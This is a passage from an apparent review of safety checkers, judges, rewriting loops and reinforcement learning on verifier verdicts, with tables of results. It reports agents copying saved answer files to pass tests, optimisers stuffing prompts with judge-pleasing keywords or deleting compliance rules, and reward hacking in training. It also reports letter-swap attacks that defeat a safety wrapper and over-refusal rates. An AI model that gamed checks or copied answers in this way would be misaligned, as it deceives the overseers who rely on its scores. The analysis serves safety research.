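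A simple refusal detector had also been the only labeller of answers to harmless requests. It checked only how a reply began, and it agreed with the language model judge barely more often than chance (kappa of 0.05). This matters because the gate had accepted several edits for reducing refusals. Many of the "refusals" were true statements such as "I can't execute tools", since the benchmark only described its tools in text. One accepted edit told the model to treat the tools as available, but its wording, which began "For benchmark tool-use tasks", would be no use to a real customer.

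With the corrected judge, the team tested the second version on 290 unused items. The unsafe rate fell from 2.8% to 0.5% for Haiku and from 2.3% to 1.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but neither change was significant. Marking alone matched the wrapper on Haiku and made no difference on GPT-5.3-Codex. The wrapper also cut GPT-5.3-Codex's refusals of harmless requests from 13.3% to 5.3%.

The gate rejected one redesign because Haiku gave one more unsafe answer, but that redesign did best on GPT-5.3-Codex, with no unsafe answers. With so few items, a gate can reject good edits as well as accept bad ones. Another redesign shortened the safety prompt whenever the rules found no risk, and GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe answers on the second set rose from two to eight. Marking outside text therefore does not fully replace the safety prompt when the model acts as an agent.

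### Results on six generators

Finally, Khan and colleagues ran the second version on six models and 300 new items, 225 of them attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were the judges. The table shows the unsafe rate on the attacks.

| Generator | No wrapper | Marking only | Full wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
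| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% |

The reductions for MAI Code and Gemma were statistically significant, and the changes for the other four models were not. These two had the highest unsafe rates without the wrapper, so it may help most when a model's own training leaves more unsafe behavior to fix. Marking alone eliminated successful injections on all six models. It did about as well as the full wrapper on Haiku 5.5 and Qwen and better on GLM, but it barely helped the two weakest models, whose failures were mostly not injections.

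The evidence for the two reductions is moderate. The researchers ran each condition once and made 18 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so about one significant result could be due to chance. No person labelled the answers. The judges were different models from those used during the loop, which is better than reusing the same ones, but they came from the same two developers and may make the same mistakes.

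The wrapper's benefit did not seem to come from its keyword rules. Attacks that the rules flagged were no more likely to get a safe answer than attacks they missed. The rules could even backfire, because when they found nothing, the wrapper sent the model a message that it had detected no harm. When attackers disguised words by swapping letters for numbers, adding a slightly later version of the wrapper raised the share of harmful agent tasks completed from 0% to 16% on Haiku 5.5 and from 12% to 28% on MAI Code. Rewording the message brought those figures down to 0% and 8%, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless agent tasks by 4 to 28 percentage points on all four models tested.

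### What went wrong in production

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes several months of running prompt-revision loops on real work. The ten test suites covered contracts, legal compliance and code quality, and each had between 9 and 100 cases.

In one compliance suite, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser identified keywords that the judge favoured and rewrote the agent's prompt to require a stock passage full of them at the start of every explanation. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

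Another loop went wrong because of an incorrect label. A program converted reviewers' comments into labels, and it marked clauses as compliant whenever it failed to find a particular phrase. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the agent correctly flagged the omission. But the program had labelled the agreement compliant, so the judge counted the correct answer as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, and the score improved. Anyone able to corrupt the feedback could steer a prompt towards unsafe behaviour in the same way.

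In a loop that tuned a judge's prompt, the optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any scores, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. These default scores were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the loop's acceptance check promoted the broken prompt.

Wahi responded by giving mechanical checks priority over the judge. The checks reject an edit if it adds more than one example, breaks the output format, or tells the agent to read files or run commands. They also normally reject an edit that changes more than two instructions. The judge, a language model, then reviews the edit, but its approval can't overturn a mechanical rejection. After an edit passes, the system reruns the working set and restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls.

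In about 50 rounds, the system logged 13 rejections and reversals. Six were edits that the reviewing model had approved and that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A reviewer that only reads the text of an edit can't reliably predict its effects. (The 13 also include the placeholder, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.)

These checks might not have stopped the keyword passage or the deletion of the tax rules, since either could be a small edit in the correct format and both raised the score. Testing on new cases would not help if the same judge or faulty labelling program scored them, because the edits would raise those scores too. The keyword passage stood out only because precision, a separate measure, had not changed.

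### Test cases that nobody should pass

One contract suite had a faulty case whose answer key listed an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, yet some runs passed all 47 cases because the agents had found saved results on the computer and copied the expected answers. Without access to those files, the agent passed 68.1% of the cases. On six suites, agents scored 100% when they could read the answers and 35.3% to 88.9% when they could not.

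Wahi now plants such unpassable cases on purpose, and a perfect score triggers an investigation before the system accepts any edit. Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that a pass doesn't prove cheating, because it could also come from a coincidence or a fault in the scoring. The method can reveal that an agent has seen the answers, but it would miss one that uses keywords to please the judge, because that agent would still fail the planted case.

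The field study is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't show how common they are. It has one author, all the models came from one family, and outsiders can't rerun the private systems. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi ran each test once. The compliance suites, which score explanations, had at most 19 cases, so 23.1% must mean 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must mean 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two rates therefore appear to come from different numbers of cases, and a single verdict could change either by several percentage points. Legal and code review also differ from deciding whether an answer is dangerous, although an optimiser could exploit a safety judge that favours certain phrases in the same way.

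### Reading the revised prompt

The keyword passage and the missing tax rules were visible in the prompt. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll examined whether revised prompts openly describe the tricks that raise their scores. They used GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. One task rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with trusting users' delusions but correcting sceptical users. GEPA's prompt told the model to look for signs of "blind trust" in the user's history and, if it found them, to confirm the user's suspicions.

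Prompts that caused frequent cheating usually described the cheating in plain English. Models that learned to cheat through training mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When another model deleted the offending lines from the prompts, cheating fell, and the useful instructions generally remained.

In a few cases, the model that made the deletions left in instructions that still led indirectly to some cheating. Also, if the generator already exploits the flaw without being told to, the optimiser does not need to write the trick into the prompt.

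## When the loops stop, and what stopping shows

Loops that rewrite prompts usually stop when the budget runs out or the scores stop rising, while loops that rewrite answers usually stop when the checker approves. Both are called *convergence*, which means that the loop has stopped making changes. But the word can refer to four events: the checker approves the answer, the text stops changing, a score levels off, or the unsafe rate levels off.

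Of the four stopping conditions, only the one based on the unsafe rate concerns safety, and measuring that rate requires a held-out judge. A report containing personal data could meet the other three conditions with the names removed but the birth dates left in. The unsafe rate can also level off while it is still too high.

### Text that stops changing

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. With the model's randomness turned off, the average share of the text that changed fell from 5.9% in the first revision to 0.03% in the tenth, and every abstract had at least one revision that changed nothing.

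With the usual randomness, 47 of the 50 abstracts had a round without changes, but only 28 were unchanged in the tenth round, so at least 19 had stopped changing and then started again. The researchers therefore suggest stopping only after two consecutive revisions that each change less than 2% of the text and alter its length by less than 3%.

A different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the final version of all ten abstracts it compared, so the writing probably did improve. But the instructions told GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim, so a false claim could survive all ten revisions. When a text stops changing, that shows only that GPT-5.5 makes no further edits to it under these instructions.

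### Rewriting as a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* is a model of something that moves between a fixed set of states, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. An answer in a rewriting loop can be in one of three states: safe, unsafe and caught by the checker, or unsafe and missed. If the checker raises no false alarms, it approves both safe answers and missed ones, so the loop rewrites only the caught ones.

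In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 700 were safe, and the checker caught 270 of the unsafe ones and missed 30. Suppose each rewrite of a caught draft has a 0.5 chance of being safe, a 0.1 chance of being unsafe and missed, and a 0.4 chance of being unsafe and caught again.

| Rewrites allowed | Safe | Unsafe and caught | Unsafe and missed | All unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 270 | 30 | 300 |
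| 1 | 835 | 108 | 57 | 165 |
| 2 | 889 | 43 | 68 | 111 |
| 3 | 911 | 17 | 72 | 89 |
| No limit | 925 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

The final row can be calculated directly. Let E be the average number of rewrites that a caught draft needs. Every caught draft gets at least one rewrite, and 40% of the time the checker catches it again, so E = 1 + 0.4E, which gives E = 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Of the drafts that are not caught again, 0.5/0.6 become safe and 0.1/0.6 become missed. The 270 caught drafts therefore end up as 225 safe answers and 45 missed ones, in addition to the 30 that the checker missed at the start.

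The loop releases 75 unsafe answers, compared with 300 without a checker, 41 with resampling and 30 with blocking. It makes the answers much safer than having no checker, but it also raises the number of unsafe answers the checker misses from 30 to 75. The checker caught 90% of the unsafe first drafts but would catch none of the unsafe answers that remain, because they have all passed it.

How quickly the loop stops is not evidence of safety. The average of 1.67 rewrites depends only on the 0.6 chance that a rewrite moves a draft out of the caught state. If every draft that left that state became missed instead of safe, the loop would stop just as soon and release all 300 unsafe answers.

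Code can also lose protections without a checker detecting it. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had language models refine programs over ten rounds. With GPT-4o and no safeguard, 43.7% of 96 series of refinements ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. When the researchers added a gate that rejected changes if a static analyser found new vulnerabilities, the share of series that lost a protection without triggering the analyser's rules rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. For example, a model might delete a function that validates users' input, and the analyser may have no rule that detects the missing function.

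That rise would be only four series out of 48, or eight out of 96, so it is weak evidence that the gate made these losses more common, but better evidence that the gate did not prevent them. Chen and colleagues then added a list of protections that the model was not allowed to remove, along with other checks, and the share fell to 2.1%. They also report that the number of vulnerabilities never rose from one round to the next, but the gate ensured this by rejecting any change that raised the analyser's count.

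### When rewriting beats resampling

Let s be the chance that a rewrite makes a caught draft safe, and m the chance that it produces a missed unsafe answer. The missed share of exits from the caught state is q = m / (s + m), and the loop releases 30 + 270q unsafe answers. Resampling releases about 41.1, so rewriting does better only if

q < (41.1 − 30) / 270, or about 4.1%.

This limit of 4.1% is also the unsafe share of approved answers under resampling. Both systems eventually replace a rejected draft with an approved answer, so the better system is the one whose replacement is less likely to be unsafe. In the example, q is 16.7%, about four times the limit. If half of all rewrites still became safe, m would have to fall from 10% to about 2.1% for rewriting to match resampling.

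Rewriting does worse here partly because half of the rewrites are still unsafe, while only 30% of new drafts are. The checker also catches only 80% of unsafe rewrites, compared with 90% of unsafe first drafts. Raising its recall on rewrites to 90% would cut the number of unsafe answers released from 75 to about 55, still more than with resampling.

But rewriting can release fewer unsafe answers than resampling when the unsafe drafts come mostly from prompts on which the generator is nearly always unsafe. In the earlier version of the example with 300 such prompts, resampling released about 198 unsafe answers. If a critique could still fix half of the caught drafts at each attempt, rewriting would release 75.

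These calculations assume that every caught draft has the same chances in every round. But the loop may fix the easy drafts first, so later rewrites may succeed less often. The calculations also assume no false alarms, no round limit, and a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same text. If the checker rejects safe drafts, q has to include what happens to them, since a rewrite could make a safe answer unsafe.

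### The 4/δ bound

In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) apply a similar calculation to a loop with a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove that software meets a written specification. Their loop has four stages: generating the code, compiling it, finding statements about the code's loops that the proof needs, and completing the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the stage is repeated after a failure. One stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ. If δ is 0.5, the average is eight attempts.

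The average would make a poor round limit. With δ at 0.5, about 36% of runs would need more than eight attempts, and about 1.1% would need more than 16. The paper's formula for long runs puts the chance of needing more than 16 at roughly 0.01%. That estimate is too low because the formula does not count the different orders in which successes and failures can occur.

The bound assumes that δ is the same for every stage and attempt, that a later stage never sends the program back to an earlier one, and that the verifier's verdict is always correct. The paper reports that 90,000 trials matched the formula. Those trials used random numbers drawn from the same mathematical model, with no code written by a language model, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't test whether the assumptions hold.

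In this model, any δ above zero guarantees that the program will eventually pass. A real program may have no chance of passing, for instance because its specification contradicts itself. A program that passes can still be dangerous if the specification leaves out the danger.

### Ceilings on self-correction

Some loops have no verifier and simply ask the model to answer again. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model these loops with two quantities from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). The *confidence level*, CL, is the chance that a correct answer is still correct after the next round. The *critique score*, CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. If accuracy starts at A₀, then after t rounds it is

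Aₜ = U − (CL − CS)ᵗ · (U − A₀), where U = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

Suppose CL is 0.95 and CS is 0.2. Then U is 0.2/0.25, or 80%. A model that starts at 60% accuracy reaches 65% after one round and about 75% after five, and continues toward 80%. At 80%, the model spoils as many correct answers in each round as it fixes wrong ones.

The starting accuracy does not affect U. Yang and colleagues call U an upper bound, but self-correction makes a model that starts above it less accurate. With the same CL and CS, a model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one round.

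The researchers tested eight models on eight sets of questions and tasks. Measurements from a single round closely predicted accuracy over five rounds. The models are now old, and none of the tests measured safety. If CL and CS stayed the same from round to round, the same reasoning would apply to a loop that rewrites every answer a fixed number of times, like the one in *Constitutional AI*. The loop's unsafe rate would then depend on how often rewriting makes safe answers unsafe, as well as on how often it fixes unsafe ones.

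With a perfect verifier, the loop keeps every correct answer and retries every wrong one, so CL is 1 and the ceiling is 100%. If the verifier misses some wrong answers, the ceiling is lower, because the loop never returns to an answer the verifier has approved. In the example of 1,000 drafts, at most 92.5% of the answers can be safe.

### Models that decide when to stop

In *Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves**, six language models each started with an empty system prompt and tools for rewriting it.

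A model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopt it or declare that no further change was needed. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in some it was asked to make itself better. Each model had three runs per goal, normally limited to 20 adopted versions each. The table shows how many runs ended with the model declaring it was finished.

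| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
| Total | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 |

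Stopping depended more on the model than on the goal, although the goal mattered a great deal for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. The exact rates are uncertain because each combination of model and goal had three runs. Grok-4's three unfinished runs hit the limit on conversation length, so they might have stopped on their own later.

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions of the prompt, and the model still did not stop. The prompt stayed at about 200 to 300 words for most of the run, but roughly 30% of its distinct words were new in each version. To test whether such changes made the answers better or worse, Stroganov generated answers under the old and new prompts and had the same model choose the better one, without labels showing which prompt had produced which answer. A choice counted only if the model made it again with the answers in reverse order. For GPT-4o, none of 20 comparisons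 produced a consistent choice.

GPT-5.1's new prompts won three comparisons and lost eight, while Claude Opus's won seven and lost one. Most of the wins for the two Claude models came from their first prompt, and their few later changes showed no clear benefit. The models judged the comparisons themselves, so the results don't establish whether the answers were objectively better. The study also did not measure how often outputs were unsafe.

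Gemini-3 Pro sometimes *oscillated*, returning to ideas it had abandoned. In one run it called itself the Gardener in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20, and the Weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19, each time criticising the persona before it. A rule that ends the loop only when the text stops changing would never end such a run. Checking for exact repeats would not help much either, because the wording changed even when the persona came back.

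A model may stop refining its answer before the answer is good enough. *RefineBench* (2025) reports that most models stopped on their own after about three or four turns, although even the best model's answers passed less than 32% of the time after five turns. Models that continued longer did not reliably do better.

### Passes that prove nothing

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a loop called FORGE, in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote control software for three robotic systems. FORGE translated the code into mathematical models, and three formal verifiers checked the models for different kinds of fault. Any failure became an instruction for the next version. All 15 runs passed every check, 12 on the second version and three on the third. None of 30 separate single attempts without feedback passed.

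Early in the project, the software that translated the code sometimes gave a verifier nothing to prove except that "true" is true, which any program satisfies. Without a correction, the loop would have counted its first version as a success. Wei and colleagues rewrote the translation to produce real requirements and added a separate audit for empty ones, which found none in the 15 runs.

The audit detects only two forms of empty requirement, so it would miss a requirement that is too weak but not empty. The proofs also apply to translated models of the code, and the researchers have not proved that the translation preserves the code's meaning. Within those limits, a pass from these verifiers is much stronger evidence than a language model's approval, because each verifier has to complete a mathematical check.

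Another experiment shows that stopping can mean little when the checks are incomplete. The researchers hid the formal verifiers' results and let the loop stop once the code compiled and the translation succeeded. All 15 runs stopped, and all 15 final versions failed at least one hidden verifier. Ten of these runs produced two versions, as many as most of the successful runs needed, so a lack of attempts does not explain the failures.

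### Round limits and stopping rules

A round limit prevents endless rewriting, but the system also needs a rule for answers that are still failing when the limit is reached. In the example of 1,000 drafts, a limit of one rewrite leaves 108 drafts that the checker still rejects. If the system blocks them, it releases 57 unsafe answers in total; if it delivers them, it releases 165. With a limit of three rewrites, it releases 72 if it blocks the rejected drafts and 89 if it delivers them.

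More rewrites produce more safe answers, but also more missed unsafe ones. In this example, each round adds five safe answers for every unsafe one missed. Rewriting is therefore better than blocking the rejected drafts only if five more safe answers do more good than one more unsafe answer does harm. If the harm is greater, the best limit is zero rewrites.

Later rounds can also be less productive than earlier ones. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) reports that repeated repairs often made progress when the feedback identified a specific place in the code and the edits stayed small. Vague feedback led to edits across many files, and later rounds then had to undo the side effects.

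*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) derives a rule for when to stop refining. The system prompts a model to make a program faster and less memory-hungry, scores each version from 0 to 1, and keeps the best one so far. Another round is worthwhile if the expected rise in the score is worth more than the round costs. Because improvements shrink as the score rises, and the best score can never fall, the optimal rule is to stop once the score passes a threshold that is the same for every round.

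Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while costs rose steadily. On 50 new programming tasks, the threshold balanced score and cost better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models tested. But the rule depends on the score measuring what matters. As with best-of-N selection, the highest-scored version may be one that the judge overrates, and the threshold will then end the loop.

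*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that allows for mistakes in the checks. A person tests a language model's claim through a series of checks and rejects it if any check fails. A score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q, where q is the highest chance that the check would pass a false claim. If the person accepts only when the score reaches 100, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 1%. If q is 0.1 for each check, two passes are enough.

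The limit q must hold even for claims that have passed the earlier checks. Running the same checker twice adds no evidence if it makes the same mistake both times. Unlike this review, a rewriting loop revises a rejected answer and checks it again. If each of ten versions had a 1% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 10%.

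## Training generators and critics on a checker's verdicts

A loop that rewrites answers doesn't change the generator's parameters, so if its checker wrongly approves an unsafe answer, one user receives that answer but the generator becomes no more likely to write others like it. In training, a wrong approval can make similar unsafe answers more likely across prompts, because the developer turns each verdict into a number and adjusts the generator to produce more answers like the approved ones.

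### How a verdict becomes a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that earned high rewards. Several of the studies below use a version called group relative policy optimisation. The generator writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the checker gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The method then calculates each answer's *advantage*,

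A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and changes the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If the checker approves 12 of 16 answers, each approved answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each rejected one has −1.73. An unsafe answer that the checker wrongly approves gets the same 0.58 as a safe one. If the checker approves all 16, every advantage is 0 and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

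Training exploits the checker's errors much more than a few rewrites do. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a trick that always fools the checker. A loop that writes five drafts per request will produce the trick in about 0.5% of requests. One pass of training over 20,000 prompts, with 16 answers each, will produce it about 320 times, before counting any effect of learning. The generator learns from these examples, so the trick becomes more common and is rewarded more often. Best-of-N selection also favours answers that fool the checker, but it starts afresh with each prompt.

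### WaltzRL

*The Alignment Waltz* describes WaltzRL, a system in which Zhang and colleagues trained a generator and a critic together. Both began as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training prompts were 10,000 attacks from the WildJailbreak collection and 10,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench that models tend to refuse. The generator wrote a draft and revised it once if the critic objected.

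The generator's reward, R, was 1 if the answer was neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The safety classifier WildGuard judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The critic's reward was

0.65 · D · L + 0.25 · L + 0.1 · F, where D = R(revision) − R(draft).

D is the improvement from the feedback. L is 1 if the critic's labels for the draft matched the labels based on WildGuard's verdicts, and F is 1 if the critic's output followed the required format. A critic earned 1 if it correctly labelled an unsafe draft and got the generator to fix it, and 0.35 if the label was right but the feedback brought no improvement.

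The researchers trained only the critic in the first stage and both models in the second. They dropped the 0.25 · L term in the second stage because most drafts were acceptable by then, and the critic might otherwise have learned to pass everything.

The second stage doesn't reward the critic for avoiding false alarms. The critic earns 0.1 whether it wrongly objects to a good draft or rightly passes it. When it objects, L is 0, so the first term disappears however bad the revision is. When it passes the draft, there is no revision and D is 0. This may help explain why the critic objected to 43% of OR-Bench drafts after the second stage, compared with 30% before it.

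The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced an unsafe answer and the percentage of harmless requests that the system refused. FORTRESS supplies both attacks and harmless requests. Here, StrongREJECT is the set of harmful requests, not the judge of the same name.

| System | Unsafe: WildJailbreak | Unsafe: FORTRESS | Unsafe: StrongREJECT | Unsafe: average | Refused: OR-Bench | Refused: FORTRESS | Refused: average |
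|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 39.0 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 45.3 | 6.0 | 25.7 |
| Untrained generator, Llama Guard 4 blocking | 16.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 48.7 | 11.0 | 29.8 |
| Trained generator, no critic | 13.2 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Trained generator, Llama Guard 4 blocking | 7.3 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 20.7 | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Untrained generator and critic | 19.4 | 17.0 | 3.8 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 12.7 |
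| Untrained generator, feedback from true labels | 10.6 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 28.2 | 5.0 | 16.6 |
| WaltzRL | 4.6 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 7.6 |

WaltzRL cut the unsafe rate on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6% and refusals on OR-Bench from 45.3% to 9.9%. But WildGuard produced every safety and refusal score in the table, so it was an in-loop judge for WaltzRL, for both rows with a trained generator, and for the row with "true labels", since it produced those labels too. The FORTRESS and StrongREJECT prompts were not in the training data, so they test whether the gains extend to new prompts, but not whether they hold under another judge.

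The real improvement depends on what share of the trained system's unsafe answers WildGuard still catches. In *Know Thy Judge*, it caught 98% of harmful answers in their original style. With that recall and no false alarms, the true unsafe rate on WildJailbreak would be about 4.7%. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, it caught only 23% of unsafe answers to disguised Chinese questions, and with that recall the true rate would be 20%. Training would have achieved nothing only if WildGuard's recall were about 12% or lower. Some real improvement is therefore likely, but these scores can't show how much.

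### The rows that WildGuard did not train

WildGuard was a held-out judge for the untrained critic and for Llama Guard 4 on the untrained generator. The untrained critic cut the average unsafe rate from 26.5% to 13.4% and average refusals from 25.7% to 12.7%. Unlike the gains in the WaltzRL row, these can't come from training towards WildGuard's verdicts. WildGuard's verdicts could still overstate the safety gain, since rewriting changes an answer's style and WildGuard missed more harmful answers when their style changed.

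The untrained critic also raised the untrained generator's unsafe rate on StrongREJECT from 0.0% to 3.8%. The critic may have labeled some correct refusals as over-refusals and led the generator to comply with those requests.

Blocking with Llama Guard 4 cut the average unsafe rate further, to 9.0%, but raised refusals from 25.7% to 29.8%. Blocking can only add refusals, whereas a critic can reduce them because its feedback can prompt a more helpful answer.

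Training had one clear benefit that WildGuard's verdicts did not measure, which was to make the critic's feedback less damaging to general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, which tests helpfulness, the untrained critic commented on 42.6% of answers, and its feedback lowered the generator's win rate from 37.2% to 32.2%. The trained critic commented on only 6.7%, and the win rate barely changed, from 35.9% to 35.3%.

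Zhang and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback is especially important for reducing over-refusal, because over-refusal was 7.6% with WaltzRL and 16.6% with feedback built from labels alone. However, WaltzRL also trains the generator. When the researchers trained only the critic, over-refusal was 14.2%, so most of the difference seems to come from training the generator.

### ShallowDefend

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) report scores from several judges that were not used in training. Before each reply, their model writes a line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then writes a decision to comply or refuse. These steps are meant to resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The system has no separate critic.

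The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with each of two rewards. The rule-based reward needs no judge because the researchers knew which conversations came from a harmful request. A simple program checked whether the model's final decision was "refuse" for those and "comply" for the rest. For the judge-based reward, the HarmBench classifier assessed the final reply, and the model could also choose to redirect the user safely.

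Even the simple rule needed protection against cheating. The researchers required models to write a reply, because otherwise a model could have earned full marks on harmful conversations by writing "refuse" and stopping. They also limited the length of each reply. When the limit applied only to the whole conversation, models learned to write long replies to the easy early messages, which left no room to answer the difficult later ones.

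The table shows results for Qwen3-8B under six judges, as the average percentage of replies rated safe across five sets of attacks.

| Judge | Before training | Rule-based reward | Judge-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 46 | 93 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50 | 93 | 88 |
| StrongREJECT | 49 | 89 | 85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 97 | 95 |
| Qwen3Guard | 49 | 92 | 84 |
| HarmBench classifier | 48 | 95 | 93 |

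GPT-5 mini was the main judge. Five other judges were each applied to five sets of attacks, giving 25 combinations. The model trained with the rule-based reward ranked first or second in all 25 and first alone in 22, while the model trained with the judge-based reward fell outside the top two in nine. One of the five judges, the HarmBench classifier, had supplied the judge-based reward, so it was not held out from that model's training, although Ma and colleagues describe all five as held out.

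The judge-based model also gained the most, 44 points, when that classifier scored it. But it gained 29 to 42 points under the other judges, so most of the improvement also appeared under judges it had not trained on. This is better evidence than WaltzRL's that training on a verdict can make answers safer. It is still limited because all six judges are language models and may share errors.

The ranks also make the lead look larger than it is. Averaged over the five additional judges, the rule-based model beat the best competing method by 7.1 points on one set of attacks but only 2.6 points on attacks written by people. On Llama, the judge-based reward did better, with an average safety score of 92.9% from GPT-5 mini against 90.4% for the rule. The study therefore doesn't show that rules are generally better rewards than judges, and the researchers don't know why the order changed.

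The downside was a large rise in over-refusal. XSTest and XSB contain harmless requests that can look harmful, and the table shows the percentage of these that each model refused.

| Model and reward | XSTest, before | XSTest, after | XSB, before | XSB, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rule-based | 10.0 | 20.4 | 30.0 | 54.4 |
| Llama, judge-based | 10.0 | 21.6 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3, rule-based | 7.2 | 26.4 | 15.6 | 56.8 |
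| Qwen3, judge-based | 7.2 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 42.6 |

After training, every model refused at least 42% of the XSB requests, though Ma and colleagues call this only "somewhat higher over-refusal". On Qwen3, the prompt asking for an assessment and a decision raised refusals to 37.9% before any training, which accounts for about half of the rule-based model's increase on XSB.

The choice of harmless training examples may explain much of the difference from WaltzRL, where over-refusal fell. Half of WaltzRL's training prompts were harmless requests that models tend to refuse. ShallowDefend's harmless examples were ordinary conversations, so a model could earn the reward by refusing anything that looked suspicious.

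A generator that learns to give safer answers does not necessarily learn to recognise unsafe ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, gave models safety training and then asked them to judge answers they had written before the training. The models gave fewer unsafe answers, but one grew steadily worse at judging and another stayed close to random guessing. Llama Guard 3 supplied the reference labels, so some of the mistakes may be disagreements with that classifier. Training models only to judge answers, with worked examples from a stronger model, also made their own answers more resistant to unfamiliar attacks. A developer who wants to use a trained generator as its own critic should test it separately in that role.

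### When wrongly approved answers win

In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 4.1% of the approved answers were unsafe. If training made every approved answer more common by the same factor, that share would stay at 4.1%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it grows instead. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check supplies the reward.)

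They call a wrongly approved answer a *hack*. Let q be the share of approved answers that are hacks. Let c, h and n be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters would most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers respectively. Training then increases q whenever

(h − c) · (c − n) + q · |h − c|² > 0.

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, if safe answers contain more warnings than rejected ones, and missed unsafe answers contain even more, learning to add warnings favours the missed answers most. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so hacks can become easier to reinforce as they become more common.

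In the simplest case, there are three answers, one of each kind, and the model has a separate parameter for each. The condition then reduces to 2q − 1 > 0, so hacks become more common relative to correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the approved answers, and a share of 4.1% would shrink. Language models share parameters across answers, so training on one answer also affects others, and this leakage can let hacks overtake correct answers from a much smaller starting share.

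Correct answers can also fall while approvals rise, if hacks make up a growing share of approved answers. If approvals rise from 73% to 90% of all answers while hacks rise from 4% to 30% of approved answers, correct answers fall from about 70% to 63% of all answers. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, training increased correct answers when hacks started at 10% of approved answers. When hacks started at 30%, correct answers rose and then fell, and at 50% they fell throughout.

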